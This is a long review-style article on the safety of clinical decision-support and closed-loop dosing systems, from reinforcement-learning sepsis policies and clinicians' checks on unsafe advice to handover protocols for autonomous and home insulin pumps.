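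*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes the values of rarely given treatments as extrapolations and warns that maximisation favours treatments that the records cannot verify. A grid of this size contains many such treatments. Patients in the training data stayed for an average of 14.42 blocks, or about 246,000 blocks in all. That is an average of 328 blocks per state and 13 per dose combination within each state. Doctors favour a few combinations in any given state, so many of the others have far fewer than 13 blocks.

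### A patient unlike every state

The other coverage gap arises when the patient is unlike past patients, whatever the dose. Clustering assigns a new patient to the state with the nearest centre, however far away it is. Suppose most patients lie within two units of their state's centre, but a woman with sepsis and undiagnosed adrenal failure lies 9.1 units from the nearest centre and 9.4 from the next. The software places her in the nearer state and recommends the usual dose for that state. Doctors may have given that dose to hundreds of patients in the state, so a count of past treatments looks reassuring even though none of those patients resembled her.

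A patient can also be close to a centre and still not belong there, because the 48 features leave things out. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid lost in ways that no electronic record captures. The system could recommend more fluid even when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. They add that the system ignores a patient's earlier states. It could therefore recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose where doctors would normally adjust it gradually.

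### The developers' safeguard and its critics

The developers limited the system's options by removing doses that doctors had rarely or never given. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time, and concludes that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never took. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

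In a state of average size, 5% is only about 16 blocks. Suppose the usual dose keeps 80% of patients alive, and a rarer dose, given to 16 patients, has a true survival rate of only 60%. The rarer dose will still appear better about 6.5% of the time. If every state had one such dose, the system would recommend the worse treatment in about 49 of the 750 states. A minimum count removes the most extreme chance results but leaves many less extreme ones.

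The safeguard doesn't help the woman with adrenal failure, because the dose it allows for her is a common one. It might even make things worse, because if she needs an unusual dose, the safeguard has probably removed it.

In early 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues questioned whether the system had learned good treatment at all, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to the developers' reply, much of the dispute concerns how to judge a dosing policy that no one has used on patients. The developers used weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value from patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy would have recommended, with extra weight given to unlikely matches.

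Few patients' treatment matches the recommendations for long. If doctors gave the recommended dose 70% of the time in each block, only 0.7^14, or about 0.7%, of patients would match through all 14 blocks, which is 116 of the 17,083. At 50% agreement, one patient would be left. The method can give partial matches more weight, but the estimate still depends on a small and unusual part of the data.

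Jeter and colleagues tested the method on a policy of giving no drugs, and in most repetitions this policy scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy excludes every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the same bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors gave. This rules out the possibility that the system scored well by recommending nothing. But they also concede that the method can rank a dangerous policy above doctors because of which patients remain in the calculation, and they do not show that the AI Clinician's score is free of a subtler version of this bias.

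The critics' attempt to reproduce the system is weaker evidence. They built a different model and used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They also presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours. The developers fairly objected that a single case from another model is little evidence about theirs, and that a data set with no untreated patients leaves out the decision whether to start treatment.

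Jeter and colleagues also asked how well the table of moves between states fits the data. The developers simulated 2.5 million patient courses using the doctors' own choices of dose and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. Rare doses hardly affect this average, so the close match provides almost no evidence about them. The developers wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses as a medical device.

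### Four known hazards

Three years later, members of the same group tested the system against dangers that doctors could specify in advance. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions and counted them at 984,269 time points in MIMIC-III. The table shows how often patients were at risk and how often their doctors then made the hazardous decision. Blood pressure in the table is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the patient's body.

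| Hazardous decision | Time points at risk | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 mm Hg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

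For three of the four hazards, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors made. For untreated patients with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant. In total, doctors made a hazardous decision at 21,489 time points, and the system recommended one at 20,079. The significance tests overstate how certain the differences are because they treat each time point as independent, although many come from the same patient.

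Some of the doctors' decisions may also have been right, even though they count as errors under a fixed blood pressure threshold. Festor and colleagues found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who had less organ failure and lower lactate (high lactate is a sign of poor blood supply) and who were not sedated. They suggest that the doctors tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well.

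The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points, a figure found by trial and error, whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions. It retrained the system with Q-learning, which updates the values directly from recorded steps without a table of moves between states. The retrained system recommended hazardous decisions at 18,929 time points, 12% fewer than doctors made and 6% fewer than the original system recommended.

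Most of the hazardous recommendations therefore remained. The system can still recommend a penalized decision, because a gain in estimated survival can outweigh a 30-point penalty on a scale from −100 to +100. If the retrained system still gives one recommendation per state, it also cannot treat a patient with a blood pressure of 54 differently from one with a blood pressure of 56 in the same state. A hard rule applied after the recommendation would catch every case that meets its definition. Neither the penalty nor the rule helps an uncovered patient whose danger does not appear in blood pressure, central venous pressure or fluid balance.

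Festor and colleagues argue that the change improved safety with little loss of performance, since the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while doctors scored 0. If the scale was still the original one, 99.5 would mean that nearly all patients survived, and 0 that half of them died. In the records behind the original system, 22.5% of patients died, which would give doctors a score of about 55. These estimates are too far from the recorded outcomes to show how much the penalty reduced performance.

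### Keeping advice within recorded practice

Newer methods build the limits into the learning, the simplest of them by counting. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) studies extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body takes over some of the work of the heart or lungs. Hospitals use ECMO only for the sickest children, and an international registry recorded just 2,394 paediatric uses in 2021. The study had data on 78 children, covering a little over 6,000 hours.

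The policy can raise, lower or maintain each of four controls, such as blood flow and oxygen flow. The team sorted the children's hourly states into 100 clusters and treated a choice as supported if doctors had made it at least a set number of times in that cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 50 hours, and doctors kept the blood flow the same in 40, raised it in eight and lowered it in two. If the minimum is five, lowering the flow is unsupported, so the policy gives it the same 4% probability as in the doctors' records. The policy assigns the other 96% to whichever supported choice has the higher estimated value. If no choice has enough support, the policy follows the doctors' recorded frequencies.

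| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.32 | 6% |

The limit works as intended, since a higher minimum keeps the policy closer to what the doctors did. The unlimited policy has the highest estimated value, but chance overestimates could also explain this. The count can overstate support because it counts hours rather than children, so five hours in one cluster may all come from a single child. It also uses the nearest cluster, so a child unlike the other 77 is still given that cluster's count.

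Another approach limits the patient states as well as the doses. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, used 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. They reason that a series of ordinary doses can still lead a patient into a condition that the records do not contain. They therefore train a "guardian", an out-of-distribution detector that draws a tight boundary around the recorded combinations of state and dose. The learning method then looks for the best policy that keeps the expected time outside this boundary below a limit and also respects limits on oxygen saturation and urine output.

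Without the guardian, one of the team's policies almost never agreed with doctors. With it, agreement rose to 55%, and the states the policy led to in simulation stayed close to the recorded ones. This is good evidence that the guardian keeps a policy near the data for patients who start out like those in the records. But it acts during training and does not check each new patient at the bedside. A hospital could use the guardian's boundary to trigger a deferral when a patient falls outside it, but the study did not test this.

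Pei and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of 25 dose combinations a doctor would choose, given the patient's current measurements as text. The system draws eight suggestions from this model, and a separate numerical model gives each one two estimates of its value. The system discards suggestions whose two estimates differ widely, then picks the one with the highest value from the rest. If the estimates differ widely for all eight, the system still chooses among them, although this is when deferring to a person would make most sense. The team acknowledges that staying close to doctors' habits does not guarantee enough records for the chosen dose.

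On 500 MIMIC-III patients, the system scored 0.881 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.667 for doctors. On 571 patients at a second hospital, its advantage shrank to 0.058 (95% interval −0.043 to 0.172), so it may have no advantage there. Much of the method's appeal is its readable inputs and explanations. Before the selection step, a numerical model that imitated doctors had the same estimated value as the language model, so the language model itself brought no measurable benefit.

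All of these figures for value and mortality, from the AI Clinician to the 2026 systems, are retrospective estimates. None of the studies used its policy to treat patients, and there are clear signs that the estimates are unreliable. Yan and colleagues estimate mortality at 1.4% under their best policy and 6.3% under doctors, a reduction of 78%, yet 15.2% of the MIMIC-III sepsis patients in the test by Pei and colleagues died in hospital. One of the two estimators in that test put the value of random dosing at −1.5, below the lowest possible value of −1, and the other put it at +0.4. The score of 0.881 would imply a mortality of roughly 6% or less. Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality, so it is hard to believe that adjusting the same two treatments would prevent more than half of the deaths.

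A prospective study could settle the matter, and Nagendran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one of the AI Clinician was under way.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

All these systems give advice, so a doctor can reject a bad dose. Habli and colleagues argue that the system adds little if the doctor works out the right dose independently, but that she is no longer a check on the advice if she accepts it without doing so.

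Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a computer screen. Doctors who saw an AI recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with doctors who saw no advice. A recommendation that also listed the most important patient features had about the same effect (85 mL an hour). Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted the dose by 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant.

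In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. The doctors first prescribed doses on their own, then saw a recommendation and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones recommending extreme under- or overdosing.

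The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe recommendations, they either stopped the advice or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They did neither for about six of the 76. The study's abstract reports the 92% as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice, which is an overstatement because some of them only asked for help. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that lets juniors use such a system would need a senior doctor available.

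False alarms matter too. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are hazardous, about the rate that Festor and colleagues found for the AI Clinician in 2022. At the rates in the simulation, doctors who saw 1,000 recommendations would stop 17 of the 20 hazardous ones and 284 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose may do no harm if the doctor's own plan is equally good, but after hundreds of needless stops, doctors might become less careful or ignore the system.

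Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that they caught the errors by recognising the dose itself as extreme. They looked at the system's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations on it or return to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then followed a script to argue for the system's advice, and two junior doctors accepted a dose they had first stopped.

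The conditions made it easier for the doctors to catch errors. They had no time pressure, they knew that no one had yet tested the system prospectively, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of doses may have overstated how well doctors would catch errors in practice.

The experiment also used familiar kinds of patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the team chose typical cases of sepsis from British intensive care, such as pneumonia and urinary infection. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. When the data doesn't cover a patient, the doctor may never have seen a similar case either, and a wrong dose copied from the nearest state could look normal. The woman with adrenal failure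 would receive a recommendation that suits most patients with sepsis, and her doctor would see nothing in the number that was a reason to stop it.

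## An autonomous insulin pump in intensive care and its handover to staff

Unlike the AI Clinician, a closed-loop system gives the dose itself, so a patient whom the data doesn't cover depends on the device stopping in time and on someone being ready to take over. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, a project whose final report was published in February 2022, studied how this could work for an insulin pump in intensive care. The pump was hypothetical, and the project's evidence consists of interviews and analyses of what could go wrong rather than tests on patients.

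### The pump and the people who discussed it

The interviews appear in full in a paper by Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Between May and November 2019, the team spoke to 26 people: 13 staff at one English hospital, four of its former intensive care patients, five technology developers and four regulators. The hospital's intensive care unit has 16 beds and about 100 nurses, and treats 1,300 patients a year. A patient there can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once.

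The interviews centred on a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis caused by pneumonia, who needs intravenous insulin. The team described the patient's care at three levels of automation. In current practice, staff check about 70 items by hand, and a nurse sets the pump and adjusts the rate as blood sugar results come in. An automated pump makes the checks by barcode and programs itself. It alerts the nurse only if something in the records makes the standard protocol unlikely to work, such as a steroid prescription or known resistance to insulin. An autonomous pump measures blood sugar continuously, selects the protocol that best fits the patient's records and then calculates an individual rate within pre-set limits.

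The project also applied three methods of hazard analysis to scenarios at different levels of autonomy. One of them, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), maps how people do a job in practice, including where they vary from the written procedure. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction* gives an example. A nurse sees that a patient will soon need insulin, finds the doctor and gets a verbal order, and the doctor writes the prescription later. A pump that accepted only electronic orders would delay the treatment. In the guidance, the pump therefore has a manual override and reminds the doctor to complete the order.

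Interviews with 26 people can identify problems but can't show how common they are. None of the interviewees had used the device they were discussing.

### Data for an unusual patient

Clinical staff were concerned about the range of situations the pump would have to handle. One member of the hospital's education staff went through the likely treatment of the patient in the scenario. Steroids and adrenaline both disturb blood sugar. Feeding may start, or stop if the patient vomits. Some drugs come diluted in 5% dextrose, a sugar solution, and others in saline. A drug in 5% dextrose running at 40 mL an hour adds 2 g of sugar an hour. Steroids, adrenaline, feeding and dextrose, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, not counting differences in doses, timing or other illnesses.

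University of York guidance requires training data to cover every operating scenario, and a unit with 1,300 patients a year could hardly do that from its own records.

Sujan and colleagues come closest to discussing rare diseases separately when they report a regulator's suggestion that simulation could supply almost unlimited synthetic data, including very infrequent scenarios. Simulation is more promising for insulin than for images of rare diseases, because a simulator can use known physiology to calculate how a steroid and a change in feeding would act together, even if no hospital has recorded that combination. But the simulator can't include a cause of insulin resistance that its builders don't know about.

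Another regulator wanted developers to report the rates of false positives and false negatives and the consequences of each. A rule based on expected harm needs the same information.

The interviewees also considered pumps whose model changes after deployment. One option is to lock the model, retrain a copy on new records and release the copy after testing. Patients must then wait for the next release to get a fix, even if staff have already found the fault. Participants from the regulatory side mentioned learning in batches with strict version control. Developers proposed a risk-based approach in which they would agree on a "change envelope" with the regulator, so that changes with little effect on the pump or its intended use would not each need new approval. However, someone must judge the effect of a change in advance, and a change that is minor for most patients can have a large effect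 on a few.

### The handover protocol

The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, written by the SAM team, lists what a hospital must define before a pump can hand over to staff. The guidance contains no figures, so the settings in the last column of the table are invented for the example that follows. They are not dosing advice.

| Part of the protocol | What the hospital must define | Setting in the example |
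|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | A boundary the pump may cross, as a sign that a handover may be near | 4 units of insulin an hour |
| Hard limit | A boundary the pump must never cross | 6 units an hour |
| Transfer state | What the pump does while it waits for a person, and for how long | Hold the current rate for up to 15 minutes |
| Safe state | What the pump does after a person has taken over | Standby: keep measuring, but leave the rate to the nurse |
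| Re-engagement criteria | When automatic control may resume | Known cause, and two hourly readings that fall as expected |
| Audit log | What the clinician needs to see to take over safely | Blood sugar, insulin rates, recorded drugs and the pump's forecast |

The hospital must also decide whether the pump has the same authority over the dose as a clinician or less, and whether the pump monitors itself or is monitored by another part of the system. Self-monitoring is weaker when the sensor is at fault. A pump whose sensor reads too low will give too little insulin and fail to detect the error, because it checks the dose against the same readings.

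### A patient whose blood sugar does not fall

Suppose the 68-year-old is a man with a blood sugar of 24 mmol/L (about 430 mg/dL) at 8 o'clock. The pump gives him 2 units an hour, with a target fall of 3 mmol/L an hour. By 9 o'clock his blood sugar has risen to 25. The pump doubles the rate to 4 units an hour, the soft limit, and puts a notice on the nurse's screen. At 10 o'clock his blood sugar is still 25.

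In the interviews, the educator described almost the same situation and wondered whether the pump would then go up to 6, 8 or 12, and when it would report that something was wrong. One solution is for the pump to forecast the dose it will need. Two extra units an hour turned a rise of 1 mmol/L an hour into no change, so each unit improved the trend by 0.5. If the response stays proportional, a fall of 3 mmol/L an hour would take six more units, or 10 units an hour in total. That is above the hard limit, so the pump can hand over at 10 o'clock instead of trying 6 units for another hour. Forecasts from so few readings are fragile, though. If the last reading had been 24, the same calculation would have given 6 units, just within the limit.

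In the University of York version of this case, the pump puts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and calls the nurse. She can see the reason for the alert, the insulin given so far and the forecast.

While it waits, the pump in the example holds the rate at 4 units. The guidance also mentions returning to the last output known to be safe, but for this man that would be 2 units, and his blood sugar would rise again. For a patient whose blood sugar is falling too fast, holding the rate for 15 minutes could be dangerous, and the pump should reduce or stop the insulin. A hospital therefore needs different transfer states for high and low blood sugar. The guidance requires a time limit but does not specify what should follow it, so the hospital also needs a rule for when nobody comes within the 15 minutes, such as an alarm to a second person.

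The nurse first checks the tubing and the syringe, because a leak would look the same as resistance to insulin. She then finds the cause, a steroid the man received early that morning on a verbal order that no one has entered in the electronic record. The pump would have alerted her at the start if the steroid had been entered. Instead, it detected the problem two hours later from its effect on his blood sugar.

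At 10:30 a doctor approves 10 units an hour, and the nurse sets the rate by hand. The pump goes into standby. The guidance's alternative is for the automatic control to switch off completely, in which case staff need to know whether insulin is still flowing. The patient's blood sugar is 22 at 11:30 and 19 at 12:30, so he meets the criteria for restarting. With the old hard limit of 6 units, however, the pump would have to hand him back to staff immediately.

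### A patient who looks normal to the pump

The University of York guidance also describes a septic patient who needs tighter blood sugar control than usual. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but this time it does not detect the need. Suppose the patient is a woman whose blood sugar should stay between 6 and 8 mmol/L, while the pump uses its normal range of 6 to 10. It keeps her at 9.5 all night on 2 units an hour. Her readings and the dose both stay within the pump's limits, so the handover protocol never starts.

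The man's problem showed up in a quantity that the pump measures and is meant to control. For the woman, the pump has the wrong target, and comparing her blood sugar with that target can't reveal the error. Under the guidance, she depends on a clinician who has learned how the pump can go wrong, reads its explanation and notices the discrepancy.

A correct explanation from the pump would list a blood sugar of 9.5, a target of 6 to 10 and a steady rate, and only someone who already knew that the patient needed a lower target would see the mistake. In the simulated ward where Festor and colleagues tested sepsis advice, doctors did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Staff also have a reason to trust the pump because it worked well with earlier septic patients, which is how automation bias develops.

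The guidance describes an "uncertainty marker" for a different situation. When the pump calculates a 70% probability that a patient needs a different dosing scale, it changes the scale and alerts the clinician. The alert is reasonable because, if the 70% is accurate, about three in ten such changes are wrong. But the marker would help the septic woman only if the pump's estimate for her were also uncertain. After treating similar patients without trouble, the pump might calculate a 95% probability that the usual range is right for her, and a rule based on expected harm would then use a misleadingly low chance of error.

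Doctors might also disagree about whether she needs tighter control at all. Frost and Harris (2026) write in *Insulin4RL*, which presents a new collection of insulin records, that the best approach to blood sugar for different groups of intensive care patients is unclear. A hospital could leave less to luck in her case by having a doctor confirm the target range when the pump starts and again at each ward round. Someone must still recognise that she is unusual, but they would be asked about her target at fixed times.

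### When new limits are enough

The autonomous pump that Sujan and colleagues describe adapts the infusion rate to the patient within pre-set limits, which is a limited form of reconfiguration, although they do not use that word. Going beyond those limits requires a clinician. One developer they interviewed expected staff to spend more of their time checking that the system was configured correctly.

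For the man on steroids, a doctor could raise the hard limit to 12 units an hour and let the pump resume. This is reasonable because the cause is known and two hours of manual control have shown how he responds to a higher dose. For the septic woman, the doctor could lower the top of the target range from 10 to 8. The pump can already measure blood sugar and adjust insulin, so neither patient needs a new model.

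A higher limit should also have an end date. When the steroid wears off or feeding stops, an insulin rate that was right at noon can cause dangerously low blood sugar by evening. The doctor could set the new limit to expire when the course of steroids ends and leave the alarm for low blood sugar unchanged. The septic woman needs that alarm even more, since a lower target leaves less room for error.

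Staff should take over when they don't know the cause, when they don't trust the sensor or the tubing, or when the patient's treatment is changing in ways the pump has no data on. If the nurse had found no steroid and no leak, raising the man's limit would have silenced the alarm without explaining why he needed five times the original dose. An unexplained rise in insulin needs can be a sign that an infection is getting worse, and a higher limit could hide that sign.

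### Alarms, attention and practice

A lower soft limit would identify patients like the man sooner, but it would also cause more false alarms. Suppose 500 patients a year receive insulin from the pump and ten of them don't respond to it. A limit that flags all ten and 10% of the others would produce 59 alarms, of which only about one in six would be real.

Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one intensive care professional already hears more than 1,000 alarms per shift, or one every 43 seconds over 12 hours. People who hear that many alarms respond late or not at all. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* includes requirements that the design determine clearly when to raise an alert and avoid overload. These two demands conflict, since any limit that catches unusual patients early will also catch ordinary ones. The man's forecast partly resolves the conflict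 by letting the pump give a quiet notice at the soft limit and sound an alarm only when it predicts that it will fail.

A pump that adjusts itself without alerting staff also gives nurses fewer occasions to observe the patient. A nurse on the unit told the interviewers that she adjusts the pumps while assessing the patient, and that automating this "would probably only free up seconds". Changing a rate also gives her a chance to look at the patient and talk to them. She said she can sometimes tell from a patient's appearance that the day will end badly, whatever the numbers are. With fewer of these observations, staff could miss signs that the septic woman needs a different target.

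The educator worried that staff would glance at a fully automated pump and assume that all was well. Sujan and colleagues note that safety researchers disagree about how much such over-reliance explains, because the term puts the blame on the individual and draws attention away from workload and organisation. Another nurse raised a question about blame that the septic woman's nurse would also face: if a patient died because a drug had stopped flowing, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

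Staff's loss of skill affects the man more. They would no longer routinely calculate doses, interpret blood sugar tests or adjust infusions, and interviewees had seen colleagues' skills decline after earlier systems arrived. The problem gets worse as the pump improves, because staff take over less often. With ten handovers a year and 100 nurses, each nurse would take over about once in ten years, under time pressure and with a patient the pump could not manage.

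The project proposes several remedies:

- Staff keep practising core skills and learn where the pump is likely to fail.
- They can override the pump at any time.
- They rehearse handovers in simulation and in dry runs on the ward.
- The hospital introduces the pump gradually, starting in low-risk areas, and reviews every handover that leads to harm or a near miss.

Rehearsal addresses the shortage of practice most directly. A nurse who does two simulated handovers a year gets about 20 times as much practice as real ones would give her. It is less clear how to rehearse for a case like the septic woman's, because a trainee who knows she is in an exercise will look for a problem. Gradual introduction also has a weakness, because low-risk areas have few unusual patients and a good record there is little evidence of how the pump will perform with them.

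The SAM project did not measure whether any of these remedies work. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) later reviewed 22 projects from the same research programme, including SAM. It identifies handover, loss of skill and poor awareness among supervisors as problems in several industries, and calls for an assurance framework centred on people, which did not yet exist. It found that only one of the 22 projects, on ambulance calls, had used a method to study the wider working environment. That count is probably too low, because SAM also used such a method, FRAM, to analyse infusions in intensive care.

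One of the car projects in the review developed a neural network to predict how a driver would respond when a self-driving system needed her to take over. The pump's handover protocol has no comparable step. It includes training for nurses but no check that the nurse is free when the alarm sounds.

### What a controller could now learn from

When the SAM team held its interviews in 2019, people could only speculate about the training data for such a pump. Frost and Harris have since assembled Insulin4RL, a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions from 12,209 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The AI Clinician's developers divided each stay into 4-hour blocks, but Insulin4RL has a decision point at every blood sugar measurement. For each one, the dataset records whether staff kept the insulin rate, changed it (and by how much) or stopped the infusion. The 140 possible inputs cover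 most of the educator's list, including adrenaline, feeding, dextrose and several steroids.

Frost and Harris first trained a network to imitate the staff. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for predicting when they would stop an infusion and 0.82 for predicting when they would leave the rate unchanged. Its doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.61 units an hour. The records therefore contain enough information to predict ordinary practice fairly well.

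Frost and Harris also trained policies by offline reinforcement learning, and these scored higher than the staff. The scores are retrospective estimates, like those for sepsis treatment, and they warn that their method can give wrong values outside the recorded data. The same algorithm also learned different policies from the same records depending on how it discounted later decisions. In one version, each decision counted 5% less than the one before, whether ten minutes or six hours had passed. In the other, the discount grew with every minute.

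Several gaps in the data matter for the two patients. Frost and Harris removed every change of more than 5.5 units an hour as an outlier, to keep models within a safer range. This filter would remove the nurse's change for the man on steroids, from 4 to 10 units. A controller could still reach 10 in two smaller steps, but it would have learned nothing from times when staff judged that a patient needed a large change at once.

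The list of inputs also omits hydrocortisone, the steroid that doctors usually give in septic shock. It contains no diagnoses, blood pressure or temperature, so a controller would have to infer sepsis from antibiotics, laboratory results and drugs that raise blood pressure. It also leaves out what staff saw at the bedside. All the patients come from one US institution.

Low blood sugar, the most immediate danger of insulin, is rare in the data. Infusion episodes averaged 0.4 readings below 4 mmol/L, or roughly 5,500 in all, and at least half of the episodes had none. Staff measured blood sugar only about once every hour and a half, so changes between readings went unrecorded. The pump in the SAM scenario would measure continuously and would have to act on such changes.

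The reward that Frost and Harris used depends only on the next blood sugar reading:

R = max(0.051 − 0.1f², 0.51 − f²), with f = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

Here G is the blood sugar in mg/dL. The reward is highest at about 112 mg/dL (6.2 mmol/L) for every patient, so training on it does not push a controller towards different targets for the septic woman and the patient in the next bed. The formula also penalises low blood sugar too lightly. A reading of 2 mmol/L can quickly make a patient lose consciousness, yet it scores −0.39, compared with −0.63 for a reading of 25 mmol/L. Other researchers can use a different reward with the same data, and Frost and Harris suggest tailored rewards and separate policies for subgroups as future work.

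Even with a better reward, the pump would not learn how to hand over to staff. Staff controlled all these infusions themselves, so the records contain no case in which an autonomous pump alerted a nurse, waited for the nurse or resumed control too early.

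## Home insulin pumps that return control to the patient

The intensive care pump in the SAM interviews was hypothetical, but people use closed-loop insulin pumps at home every day. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. According to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these pumps, the MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. When such a pump stops automatic dosing, the patient or a parent takes over instead of a nurse, and researchers have counted how often this happens.

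### How the pump controls blood sugar

An automated insulin delivery system combines a sensor under the skin that estimates blood sugar, an algorithm that calculates a dose and a pump that delivers it. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that the usual type is called "hybrid" because the user must still program the insulin for meals. The MiniMed 780G, the successor to the 670G, adjusts the background dose every five minutes and adds correction doses when needed. Its target blood sugar is 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, as *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability* describes.

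Most of these algorithms are formulas that engineers designed, not models trained on patient records. Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, report that the 780G is available in more than 40 countries and combines fuzzy logic (rules with graded conditions) with proportional–integral–derivative control. The basic form of the latter is:

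dose rate = K_P × e + K_I × ∫e dt + K_D × de/dt

Here e is the difference between the measured blood sugar and the target. The first term responds to the current difference, the second to how large it has been and for how long, and the third to how fast it is changing. Engineers choose the three constants K.

The constants and limits of a designed formula suit the patients its engineers expected, and the evidence for its safety comes from the people who enrolled in trials. Because the formula is not trained on patient records, its coverage gaps are in the test data.

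### What ends automatic mode

The fallback is manual mode, which MiniMed's guide for school nurses describes as delivery at preprogrammed background rates, with the user calculating or entering the other doses. The table combines the exit conditions for the 670G from *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) with the manufacturer's list for the 780G from *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature*. The last column is an interpretation.

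| What ends automatic mode | Pump | What it usually detects |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor signal or disconnected transmitter | Both | Device fault |
| Sensor at the end of its life | 670G | Routine upkeep |
| Blocked infusion set or other delivery problem | 670G | Device fault |
| Blood sugar beyond set limits for too long | 670G | Unusual patient or device fault |
| Four hours of dosing from past insulin use instead of sensor readings | 780G | Mostly sensor problems |
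| Four hours with all insulin suspended by hand | 780G | User's action |
| Automatic mode switched off | Both | User's choice |

Only the blood sugar limits respond directly to the patient's condition, and even they can't distinguish an unusual patient from a fault. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020), a study in Qatar, reports six episodes of high blood sugar that needed help by telephone. Blocked infusion sets caused four of them and influenza caused two. A handover makes sense in both situations, but a blocked set needs replacing, while a child with influenza may need more insulin.

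The 780G's list of triggers does not include high blood sugar. Dropping that trigger spares users many interruptions, but high blood sugar was the trigger most likely to identify an unusual patient.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes a more specific sign, recommending that a device alert the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The man on steroids in intensive care would have fitted this description. A pump that stays at its minimum would suggest instead that the patient needs hardly any insulin or that the sensor reads too low. Delivery at a limit is more informative than a high reading because the algorithm's correction has already failed, though a blocked tube would look the same.

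### How often patients have to take over

The early results for the 670G depended heavily on the setting. In the trial by Forlenza and colleagues, children aged 7 to 13 spent a median of 81% of the time in automatic mode, with 5.8 exits a week. Most exits followed prolonged high blood sugar, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration (a finger-prick test to correct the sensor). No child withdrew during the three months of automatic use, and 102 of 105 chose to keep the pump afterwards.

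Results in ordinary use were much worse. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that 30% of young people stopped using the 670G within six months. Diabetes Research Connection, apparently describing the same study, reports that time in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth. A conference abstract by Berget, who led the research team, reports that 49% of youths had stopped using the closed loop within a year.

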